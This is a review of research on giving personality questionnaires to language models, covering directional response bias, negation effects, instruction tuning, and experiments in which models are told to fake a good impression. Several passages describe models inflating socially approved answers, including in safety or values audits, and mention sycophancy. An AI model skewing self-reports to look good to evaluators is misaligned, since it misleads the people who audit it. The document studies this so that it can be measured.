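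A reversed item is easiest to interpret when it doesn't also add a "not", because models can react to the negation itself. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports a test of 29 models on short logic problems, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Some questions asked "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", and others used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. The logic is the same, but average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 33.6% with the "not" versions.

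The strongest models were among the worst affected. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of the questions with a prefix and 66% of those with "not", and its accuracy fell from 78% to 21%. It apparently treated "Is it not correct that...?" as an invitation to agree, as English speakers often do. A "not" elsewhere in the question did less harm, with average accuracy at 56.5% on "Is it not probable that...?". Negated personality items are statements, so they lack this ambiguity, but the experiment shows how much the effects of two logically equivalent reversals can differ. Hasan and colleagues also found no universal lean towards either answer, as 15 of the models favoured "yes" overall and 14 favoured "no". They had turned off or minimized step-by-step reasoning where they could.

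Swapping the answer labels tests whether an option's position matters while keeping the question the same. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that a personality test is reliable for a model only if the model gives the same answers when the options are reordered. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but a model that always picks the most flattering answer would meet it. Tjuatja and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options significantly changed the answers of seven of their nine models.

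A preference for the last option is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because "no" usually comes last. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* found that most of the models it tested favoured "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice depended on whether the question was about acting or not acting. In everyday dilemmas from Reddit, according to 404 Media, the difference between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for four models. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" is at once a verdict, a word and the last option. Huang attributes the bias to the order and wording of the answers rather than to changes in the models' moral judgement. To separate the three, a researcher has to vary the order of the options, their wording and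 the question's meaning.

Third-person wording changes whose answer the model is giving. Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations for why third-person wording reduced socially approved answers, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. The model may be less likely to treat the question as an evaluation, it may have less reason to agree with the user, or it may switch from playing a person to predicting what that person would say.

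Indirect questioning is also hard to apply to a model's description of itself. Survey researchers ask people about "others" because the answers often reveal people's own views. A model asked how a typical language model would answer might just report what it has learned about language models. If its answers became less flattering, they could be a more candid description of itself or a negative description of other models.

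## Comparisons between models and between stages of training

When two language models get different scores on a questionnaire, they may differ in the trait it measures or just in how they tend to answer. Meyer and colleagues separated the two by giving 56 instruction-tuned models the 300-item IPIP inventory, in which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed. The study compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people.

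Of the 56 models, 46 have public weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten are proprietary and include versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok. The researchers presented each item in a fresh context, with the same wording that people had seen. They set the temperature to zero and treated each model as one respondent.

The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse means, which is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in directional response bias.

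| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without five models that never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Directional bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models, but only 9% to 16% of the variance between people. Five models answered all 300 items with the same number, which is the most extreme bias possible. Excluding them lowers the figure for models only to about 78% to 87%.

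The sample is less varied than it looks, because it counts different sizes of the same model as separate respondents, and half of the open models have at most about 7.5 billion parameters. The reported confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow. Even so, the lowest bound of any interval for the full panel is +0.42, which implies a bias share of 71%.

### Why the models looked consistent

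Meyer and colleagues also used 24 instruments from a study of risk taking that 1,507 people had completed. These included questionnaires on subjects such as impulsivity and tasks in which respondents choose between gambles. With the five personality traits, this made 29 instruments, ranging from entirely forward-keyed to evenly balanced.

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. Across all 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (correlation −0.95). This relationship was weaker for people (−0.41), and their answers stayed reasonably consistent on balanced instruments.

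Keying can have this effect when respondents differ only in how readily they agree. Those who agree most score high on every forward-keyed item and, once answers are flipped for scoring, low on every reverse-keyed item. Items with the same key then correlate positively, and items with opposite keys correlate negatively. A scale with only forward-keyed items has no negative pairs, so it looks very consistent. A scale with two items of each key has two positive pairs and four negative ones, so its average correlation is below zero and its alpha is negative. If respondents differed only in the trait, every pair would correlate positively regardless of keying.

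A ten-item scale with an average correlation of 0.61 between items has an alpha of 0.94. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the items measure the same thing, which may well be true, but the items could all be measuring a preference for high numbers.

The 29 instruments differ in content as well as keying, and several are parts of the same questionnaire, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the pattern held in all ten prompting conditions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The conditions differed in whether the models could see earlier items and which end of the scale came first, and some included the answer histories of real participants. Models above and below 7.5 billion parameters gave similar results.

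Trouble with negation doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. The impulsivity questionnaire includes reverse-keyed items, but only one of its 30 items contains an explicit negation. Leaving out the negated items on the personality inventory made little difference.

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, so that 1 means "very accurate" and 5 means "very inaccurate", but they have not tested this. A preference for high numbers would then mostly cancel out without new items, though a preference for the word "accurate" would remain. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't solve the problem, because all the items still share the same bias.

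### Gambling tasks have the same problem

Choices between gambles can be biased, as self-descriptions can, because a preference for one answer label can look like a taste for risk. Meyer and colleagues found that consistency collapsed on balanced tasks, as it did on balanced questionnaires. The bias averaged 0.51 in size on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality inventory. The researchers suggest that models may have seen more about personality tests than about risk measures in their training data.

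Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that in one of the gambling tasks, the label of the risky option depends on whether the gamble involves gains or losses. Many people avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. A model that did the same would keep choosing the same label, and the method would count its real risk preferences as bias. This doesn't affect the questionnaire results, but it makes the findings on that task harder to interpret.

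### Creating a profile by choosing items

Suppose a model has an average trait level of 3 on both agreeableness and neuroticism, and a directional bias of +0.5. If a researcher measures agreeableness with forward-keyed items and neuroticism with reverse-keyed ones, the scores are 3.5 and 2.5, and the model looks kind and calm. Reversing the keying of both sets gives 2.5 and 3.5, and the same model looks unkind and anxious. This can happen without anyone choosing items dishonestly, because the standard scales already differ in their keying.

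Meyer and colleagues calculated separate profiles from the forward- and reverse-keyed items of 14 instruments. The average size of the bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across the models. The mean was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

The human figure somewhat understates individual people's bias, because it averages thousands of people, and the yea-sayers and nay-sayers among them cancel out. The proprietary models compare better with individual people on the personality inventory. Their typical bias matched the human median in size on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the median on openness and extraversion, and was in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare models with the average person because random noise in individual people's answers makes their biases look larger.

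### Larger models, proprietary models and the direction of the bias

Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five personality traits, and none was statistically significant. Proprietary models were significantly less biased than open ones on agreeableness (p = .007) and neuroticism (p = .028), although the second result would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing five traits.

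The evidence that more capable models are less biased therefore comes mainly from the proprietary models, which differ from the open ones in much more than capability. The proprietary models' forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, though more weakly than the open models'. There were only ten proprietary models, so it is hard to say how much of the variance between frontier models is due to bias.

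The direction of the bias also varied, with some models leaning towards the upper end of the scale and others towards the lower end. This rules out simple acquiescence as a general explanation, because a tendency to agree should have pushed all the models towards the upper end. The variation also fits the mixed preferences for "yes" and "no" that Hasan and colleagues found on logic problems.

Random noise doesn't explain the bias, because each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and tasks. Meyer and colleagues also doubt that it comes from sycophancy, the tendency of trained assistants to tell users what they want to hear, since sycophancy should push models towards agreement. They leave the cause open, and training might still be responsible if different developers' methods bias models in different directions. Comparing the bias before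 and after instruction tuning would help settle this, but Meyer and colleagues tested no base models.

### What changes with instruction tuning

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the trait scores of base models and their tuned versions, but did not examine directional bias. They gave a 44-item Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

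The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. The researchers put the differences at roughly 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations. However, their statistical test used all of a model's trait scores together to predict whether it was tuned. If two models differed only in openness, the one that scored one standard deviation higher had about 4.4 times the odds of being tuned. Extraversion and conscientiousness didn't help to identify tuned models in this test, but their averages may still have changed.

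A greater tendency to agree can't explain these results on its own, because it would have raised both openness and neuroticism, and neuroticism fell. Eight of the inventory's ten openness items are forward-keyed, as are most of the neuroticism items.

Tuned models also gave less variable answers. The paper reports a reduction of 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, although one of its figure captions gives 60% to 66%. Agreeableness was the only trait without a significant reduction. All five personality traits predicted self-regulation in the tuned models, while only conscientiousness and agreeableness did in the base models.

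Han, Kocielnik and colleagues interpret these stronger links as a more coherent, human-like profile. Social desirability bias would also produce them, because good self-regulation is a socially approved trait and every link ran in the approved direction. Extraversion had the strongest link, although studies of people have found mixed results for it. The pattern looks more like a general preference for socially approved answers than a close copy of human personality.

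*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) measured the effects of two stages of tuning separately in a 7-billion-parameter model, using a personality test designed for language models. Training on example responses raised agreeableness by 22.9 percentage points, lowered extraversion by the same amount, and cut Dark Triad scores by 81.1% on average. Further training on preferences between responses changed little.

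Most of the change came before preference training, even though that is the stage that most obviously rewards pleasing answers. This may be because the preference data contained similar numbers of examples at the high and low ends of the traits. The result comes from a single family of models, and other preference data might have a larger effect. Extraversion fell, so tuning doesn't push every trait towards its socially desirable end.

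### Self-presentation or a change in character

Tuning may teach a model to describe itself favourably, or it may really make the model more considerate and even-tempered, as developers intend. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure other than self-description, taken before and after tuning.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that tuning shapes outputs more than dispositions, largely because the tuned models' trait scores poorly predicted their behaviour on other tasks. But they ran those tasks only on tuned models, so the results suggest that the questionnaire scores are a poor guide to behaviour but can't show that tuning left behaviour unchanged.

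*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested four pairs of base and tuned models with questionnaires and also measured how likely each model was to give prewritten replies to people's requests for advice. Questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness nearly always rose after tuning, but the corresponding scores from the replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five.

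Tuning changed the replies in much the same way in each pair of models. The researchers compared the changes across all ten values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of change match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The changes in replies had an average similarity of 0.78 between pairs. Within pairs, however, the average similarity between the changes in replies and the changes in questionnaire answers was −0.10.

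The two measures did not move together, as they should have if both tracked the same change in character, so at least one of them must measure something else. Tuning also changed how the models were inclined to reply to other people, which counts against the idea that it affects only self-description. It seems likely that tuning changes both self-description and replies, and that the questionnaire is a poor guide to the change in replies, though the evidence comes from only four pairs.

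Both comparisons assume that a base model's score describes a particular character. But a base model has learned to continue text from many different writers, so it may not answer questions about itself as any one character. If its answers are partly random, its scores will tend towards the middle of the scale, and any model that learns to answer systematically will appear to have changed its personality.

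### How a shared shift fits with biased differences

A shift towards approved answers doesn't add to the differences between models if it is the same for all of them. Tuning could therefore push models towards approved answers even though most of the difference between tuned models comes from directional bias. Four invented models' answers to an agreeableness questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5, illustrate this.

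| Model | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| X | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
| Y | 3.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| Z | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | −0.3 |

All four models look very agreeable. The correlation between their means on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is +0.8, so directional bias accounts for 90% of the variance between them. Lowering every trait estimate by one point would make the models look average but wouldn't change the correlation. The models can therefore all have a strong social desirability bias even when directional bias accounts for most of the differences between them.

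Meyer and colleagues report that their models scored near the midpoint on every trait, so their results don't show a strong shift towards approved answers. Many of the models were small, and the five that never varied their answers have trait estimates of exactly 3. They also showed each item alone, and Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's neuroticism was close to average under that condition.

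The shift toward socially desirable answers also varied widely between models in the batch-size experiment by Salecha and colleagues, and such differences count as trait variance. Some of the 10% to 19% of variance attributed to traits may therefore reflect differences in social desirability bias, and real differences in character could account for even less.

### Evidence that trait scores can be reliable and valid

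Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about trait scores. They tested 18 models with the 300-item inventory that Meyer and colleagues used and with the shorter 44-item one. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

The researchers created 1,250 versions of each item's prompt by combining 50 short biographies with five sets of instructions and five answer formats. One biography described someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. The model had to answer each item in a way that matched the biography, without seeing the other items. The researchers then checked whether prompt versions that produced a high score for a trait on one inventory also did so on the other. The table shows the average correlations for six base models and their tuned versions.

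| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o and the 540-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM (PaLM after instruction tuning) had the highest correlations, at 0.90. Larger tuned models generally did better than smaller ones. The tuned models' scores also correlated sensibly with 11 other questionnaires. For example, agreeableness correlated negatively with aggression in most of the larger tuned models.

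Directional bias would not easily explain these results. A constant lean towards high numbers would not affect the differences between versions of the prompt. Even if the answer format changed the bias, the nearly balanced keys of the longer inventory would cancel most of the effect. The tuned models' answers evidently reflected the items' meaning well enough to describe each character coherently.

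But these correlations concern differences between characters that one model plays, while Meyer and colleagues measured differences between models in their default state. Both results can be right, because a questionnaire may be good at distinguishing the animal-shelter worker from another character played by GPT-4o but poor at distinguishing GPT-4o from Llama.

Serapio-García and colleagues' data also show signs of a general preference for approved answers. For GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, scores for different traits on the two inventories had an average absolute correlation of about 0.4, although the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. Social desirability bias could produce these correlations if it was stronger in some versions of the prompt than in others. The 11 other questionnaires are also self-reports, so they can confirm that a character's description is coherent but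 not that it is true of the model.

The near-zero correlations for base models add to the doubts about using them as a baseline. If a base model's neuroticism score on one inventory barely predicts its score on another, it is unclear what tuning has lowered. But base models do not always answer at random. In the comparison of disguised and original items, the trait an item targeted explained much more of the variance in their answers to the original personality items than would be expected by chance.

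### What repeatable profiles can establish

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, looked for stable differences between models by giving nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. The researchers presented each of the 157 items in a separate conversation.

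The models had broadly similar profiles, mostly scoring high on traits such as conscientiousness, emotional stability and fairness, and low on dominance and sadistic impulses. Directional bias can't explain this by itself. The 50-item IPIP, one of the seven questionnaires, has unbalanced keys, so a tendency to choose high numbers would raise openness and lower emotional stability, and a tendency to choose low numbers would do the opposite. The models scored high on both traits, so either they favored socially approved answers or their answers were accurate.

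These nine models were also given one item at a time, but they scored well away from the midpoint on many traits, unlike the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that Shao and colleagues' prompts included information about the questionnaire with each item. Salecha and colleagues had found that naming the survey was enough to make GPT-4's answers more flattering. The nine models are also more capable than most of the 56, and neither study tested which difference explains the different scores.

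The models differed significantly on 19 of 20 traits and attitudes. Each model's answers changed little between runs, and a classifier trained on four runs usually identified which model had produced the fifth. It was right 81% to 83% of the time using the chosen answers, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers trained it on one language and tested it on the other, its accuracy reached 78% in one direction and 73% in the other.

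But the classifier could also identify a model 67% to 78% of the time from only the items it had failed to answer after five attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, left 38% of items unanswered, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left 2%. A model's refusals and formatting errors can be as distinctive as its traits. In Meyer and colleagues' study, five models each gave the same number for every item. Their scores would also be perfectly repeatable, but would contain no information about personality.

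Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, tested the repeatability of 22 models' scores on 11 questionnaires in Russian. They put each whole questionnaire into one prompt and ran it three times at each of several temperatures. Scores on the main personality questionnaires hardly changed, while scores for anxiety and depression varied much more.

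Part of this contrast may come from how Fedorinina and colleagues measured variation: they divided the standard deviation by the average score. A standard deviation of 1 is 2% of an average of 50 but 50% of an average of 2, so small changes can make scales on which models report few symptoms look unstable. They warn about this, though they don't think it explains all of the largest values.

They also found high neuroticism in almost all the models, whereas Shao and colleagues found high emotional stability. The two studies used different models, languages, questionnaires and prompts, so we can't tell which of these caused the disagreement. Each profile was repeatable under its own conditions but may not describe the models more generally. Ye and colleagues likewise report that a model can show different traits when the conversation topic or system instructions change.

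Repeating a questionnaire shows how much of a score is random. To find out whether the stable part reflects a trait, a researcher has to change something that should not affect the trait, such as the items' keys, and check whether the score stays about the same. Shao and colleagues partly tested this by trying an alternative prompt. Much of the difference between models remained, but some answers changed, especially on moral questions. The comparison is imperfect because they used the two prompts more than two months apart, and the companies may have updated the models in between.

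Models can nevertheless differ systematically in how they respond to particular items. *Machine individuality* analysed 74.9 million ratings in which ten open models scored more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality. Agreement among the models explained 32.1% of the variance on average. Another 16.9% came from individual models' reactions to particular words, after the analysis removed each model's general tendency to rate high or low. The share from these reactions ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word suggests a gender.

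A model's unusual reactions on one quality also helped predict its reactions on others, and did so better than other models' reactions. Similar quirks might help explain how a classifier can recognize a model from its questionnaire answers even when the trait scores reveal little. An unusual reaction to the word "party", for example, could affect a model's answer to one extraversion item without making the model more or less extraverted overall. The researchers leave open whether such differences persist in context and whether they predict how models behave.

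## Experiments that tell the model to fake, and forced-choice questionnaires

Psychologists can also study flattering answers with instructed-faking experiments, in which people fill in the same questionnaire twice, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression. The person and the items stay the same, so the difference between the two scores shows how far someone who wants to look good can move the result.

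Much of this research concerns hiring, where applicants have a reason to fake. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, report that faking makes personality tests less valid, though the tests still predict something useful. People told to fake in an experiment usually shift their answers more than real applicants do, so such experiments measure something close to the worst case.

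Forced choice is one remedy for faking, since an applicant who must choose between "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" can't claim both in full. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier human studies of the two formats. According to Stehlík's *Fighting with faking in personality assessments* (2024), the analysis included only studies with matched versions of each test, because a difference between unmatched tests might come from their content.

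Okada and colleagues ran an instructed-faking experiment on nine language models, using both formats.

### Fifty invented people

Okada and colleagues had each model play 50 invented people with known trait profiles, so they could check its answers against those profiles. For each person, they drew five trait levels at random, using the correlations between traits that researchers have found in people, and turned the levels into descriptions with words such as "extremely" or "a bit". The prompt told the model to answer as that person would.

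The two instructions came from a 1997 study of human faking. One asked the respondent to be as honest as possible, and the other to give a really good impression. Each persona answered under both instructions and in both formats, so each model completed 200 questionnaires. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, each in three sizes.

### Pairing statements that sound equally good

Forced choice does little against faking if one statement is plainly more flattering. Anyone trying to look good would choose "Respect others" over "Shirk my duties". *Does Forcing Reduce Faking* (2019), a meta-analysis of human studies, found that forced-choice tests were harder to fake when their statements were balanced for desirability.

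Okada and colleagues therefore first measured how desirable each statement was. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate 100 IPIP statements 30 times, from 1 (very undesirable in an adult) to 9 (very desirable), and averaged each statement's 60 ratings. They dropped two statements about voting because politics and national differences affect the answers.

A program then chose 30 pairs from the remaining 98 statements. The statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each combination of two traits had to appear three times, so each trait appeared in 12 pairs. Within those limits, the program made the largest gap in desirability between paired statements as small as it could, then reduced the other gaps. The gaps averaged 0.03 points, and the largest was 0.18.

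| Statement | Trait and key | Rating | Paired with | Trait and key | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Am the life of the party" | Extraversion, forward | 6.47 | "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" | Openness, forward | 6.45 |
| "Respect others" | Agreeableness, forward | 9.00 | "Remain calm under pressure" | Neuroticism, reverse | 9.00 |
| "Get back at others" | Agreeableness, reverse | 1.03 | "Shirk my duties" | Conscientiousness, reverse | 1.03 |
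| "Do things according to a plan" | Conscientiousness, forward | 7.93 | "Have a vivid imagination" | Openness, forward | 7.93 |

In the Likert version, the model rated each of the 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the paired version, a graded forced choice, it gave 30 answers from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate). University of Illinois' *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities* (2023) reports that people's scores in the graded format are more reliable than with a plain either/or choice, and harder to fake than Likert ratings.

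### Why counting choices fails

The simplest way to score the answers would be to give a point to whichever trait each one favours. A respondent who picks "Respect others" over "Remain calm under pressure" earns a point for agreeableness. So does one who picks "Shirk my duties" over "Get back at others", because they rejected the vindictive statement.

But 30 pairs always produce 30 points, so every respondent averages 6 points per trait across the five traits, whether they are kind, diligent, calm, outgoing and curious or the opposite of all five. A respondent can score higher on one trait only by scoring lower on another. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they compare a respondent's traits with each other and not with other people's.

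The fixed total also creates false correlations. Suppose the five scores have the same variance, v, and an average covariance of c. Their total never changes, so its variance is zero:

5v + 20c = 0

This makes c equal to −v/4 and the average correlation between traits −0.25, however the traits are actually related. In the human data that Okada and colleagues used for their personas, the socially desirable ends of the traits correlate positively, at about 0.31 on average.

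### Scoring the difference between two statements

Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's traits from the probability of each answer. Their model for pairs assumes that each statement has a utility for the respondent, meaning how well it fits. The utility is

μ = k × a × θ

where θ is the respondent's level on the trait, k is +1 or −1 for the statement's key, and a is how strongly the statement reflects the trait. The answer to a pair depends on the difference between the two utilities:

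η = (μ of the right statement − μ of the left statement) / √2

A positive η shifts the answer towards the right statement, and a negative η shifts it towards the left. Dividing by √2 keeps the scale similar to that of a single statement. Six thresholds divide the range of η into the seven answers. The researchers estimated the strengths, thresholds and trait levels together from the data, and scored the Likert answers with a similar model without the subtraction.

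Take the pair "Am the life of the party" (left) and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (right). Suppose a persona's extraversion is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its openness 0.5 below, and that both statements have a strength of 1. The utilities are 1.5 and −0.5, so η is −2/√2, or about −1.4. With thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the model predicts a 71% chance of an answer favouring the party statement, 16% for "about the same" and 13% for an answer favouring fantasy. (The strengths and thresholds here are invented.)

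Now suppose that faking good adds 1 to the persona's utility for each statement. The utilities become 2.5 and 0.5, but the difference is still −2, so the predicted answers don't change. On a Likert scale, both ratings would go up.

### How far the scores moved

For each persona and trait, Okada and colleagues subtracted the honest score from the fake-good score. They then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences, which gives Cohen's d_z, and reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more flattering profile. An average difference of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, gives a d_z of 2. Because d_z depends on how much the differences vary between personas, it can't be compared with the 1.2 human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

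| | Likert items | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 60 | 60 |
| Answers | 60 | 30 |
| Significant shifts towards approved traits, out of 45 | 45 | 4 |
| Usual size of a model's average shift (d_z) | Above 0.5 | 0.5 or below |
| Correlation with the personas' true traits under honest instructions | Often higher | Mostly 0.50 or above |

The 45 comparisons come from nine models and five traits. On Likert items, every model's score on every trait moved in the approved direction. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts as comparable to those in the human faking studies that Speer and colleagues combined, but they treat the human figures as a rough guide because those studies used many different questionnaires and scoring methods and didn't always control for desirability.

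Matched pairs reduced the average shift for every model, especially those that had shifted most on Likert items. Some models still shifted noticeably, and size did not reliably predict which ones. Some small models shifted very little on the pairs, while some larger ones shifted measurably in both formats.

Comparing 45 with 4 slightly overstates how well the pairs work. With 50 personas and a correction for this many comparisons, a shift is significant only if d_z reaches roughly 0.5. Okada and colleagues call anything up to 0.2 negligible, so the 41 non-significant results could include a good number of small but real shifts. The average shifts also fell sharply, though, so the general result doesn't depend on the significance tests.

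Accuracy fell somewhat as well. Okada and colleagues measured it by correlating the estimated traits with the ones they had given the personas, treating 0.50 as acceptable and 0.70 as strong. Most models stayed above 0.50 on the pairs, but Likert items often gave higher correlations. The comparison somewhat favors the Likert format, which collected twice as many answers. Each trait had 12 Likert ratings or 12 pairs, but each answer to a pair covered two traits.

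### What the matched pairs leave out

An average shift near zero doesn't show that the fake-good answers were accurate. Suppose a model told to make a good impression treats the statements in every pair as equally flattering and answers 4 throughout. Extraverted personas would then look less extraverted and introverted ones less introverted. The two changes would roughly cancel, leaving d_z close to zero even though the answers contained no information about the personas. Correlating the fake-good answers with the true traits would reveal this, but the comparison of accuracy between formats uses the honest answers.

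A more basic limitation of matched pairs is that the subtraction that removes much of the flattery also removes much of the trait. In the worked example, adding 1 to both utilities left the answer unchanged, whether the extra point came from exaggeration or from a persona that really is more outgoing and more imaginative. Scores on balanced Likert items include both flattery and the trait, and nobody can separate them.

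This could affect the whole questionnaire. Okada and colleagues required at least 40% of the pairs to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. This should help, because a respondent high in both traits would clearly prefer the forward-keyed statement. But all twelve of the mixed pairs include neuroticism, for which a low score is the approved one. If neuroticism is scored as emotional stability, the two statements in each of the 30 pairs describe either the approved ends of their traits or the opposite ends. A respondent who moved one unit toward the approved end of all five traits would therefore give nearly the same answers as before. The changes don't cancel exactly, because some statements reflect their traits more strongly than others, but the remaining difference may provide little information about the respondent's overall level.

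The accuracy results can't rule this out. Suppose a test perfectly measured how each of a persona's traits compared with that persona's average, but gave no information about the average itself. Given the correlations that Okada and colleagues used to create the personas, the test's scores would still correlate at about 0.74 with the true traits, above their threshold for a strong result.

Okada and colleagues recommend matched pairs for comparative audits and for surveys about safety, fairness and values, where a model's answers might be skewed toward what looks good. The pairs should be useful for testing whether a model is more agreeable than it is conscientious. But an auditor more often wants to know whether the model is agreeable or conscientious enough, which depends on the overall level of each trait. Matched pairs could give much the same result for a model with poor scores on every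 trait as for one with excellent scores on every trait.

Pairs that differ in desirability would help recover the trait level, but they also make faking easier. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures* examines this trade-off in people and concludes that test designers can find a workable balance. Nobody seems to have looked for one for language models.

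### Whose idea of desirability

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated the desirability of the statements and took the test. Their ratings correlated almost perfectly (0.993), but the two models could share the same mistakes. *Expanding the methodological toolbox* (Hommel, 2023) had already proposed machine ratings as an alternative to human ones, which take longer to collect.

Okada and colleagues checked for this by having both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated 0.95 with the human ratings. Because the adjectives ranged from very bad to very good, even a correlation this high leaves room for sizeable errors. If the models rated the questionnaire statements about as well, their ratings would typically be off by nearly a point on the nine-point scale. The average gap of 0.03 within pairs is therefore much smaller than the likely error in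 the ratings, at least when they are taken as estimates of what people think.

Using model ratings instead of human ones to build the pairs may not matter much for testing language models. A model that is trying to look good presumably relies on its own idea of what looks good, so model ratings could be a better basis for the pairs. However, the seven models that didn't rate the statements may have different ideas of what looks good. The choice of raters would matter more if researchers gave the same pairs to people, as Okada and colleagues suggest.

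Desirability also depends on who is asking. The raters judged each characteristic for an adult in general, but *Does Forcing Reduce Faking* found that people inflate the traits most relevant to the job they want. "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" both scored 7.93, but a model that treated the questionnaire as a safety audit might well rate planning as more desirable. Pairs matched for general use may therefore be unequal in that setting.

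### Forced choice without an instruction to fake

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared Likert and forced-choice formats by asking six models how similar 120 IPIP statements were to their "nature" as an AI. In the Likert version, the models rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, they ranked sets of three statements about different traits from most to least similar.

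The models themselves had rated the statements for desirability from 1 to 10. Ratings within a set could differ by up to two points, so the matching was much looser than in the later study. The researchers built five versions of the ranking test, so that each statement was grouped with different statements, and showed every set in all six possible orders.

In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, moderate on openness and low on neuroticism. Extraversion was low to moderate on the Likert items and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues think the lower score is closer to the models' real character, since a model has no need to socialize.

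The scoring is another possible explanation. Li and colleagues gave the top-ranked statement +1, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −1, and reversed the signs for reverse-keyed statements. This is a form of counting and has the same problem. If the three statements in a set all describe the approved ends of traits, or all describe the opposite ends, the points add up to zero whatever the ranking, provided neuroticism is again counted as emotional stability. Most sets are like this because their statements were matched for desirability.

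A model might have Likert scores of 6 for conscientiousness and agreeableness, 5 for openness and emotional stability, and 4, the midpoint of the scale, for extraversion. Its average is 5.2, so a test that only compares its traits with each other would place extraversion 1.2 points below its average. The model would look introverted because it scored higher on the other traits.

Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is more reliable, on the basis of a consistency index for each format.

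| Model | Ranking index | Likert index | Average gap between forward- and reverse-keyed Likert items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.333 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.784 | 0.853 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 2.1 |

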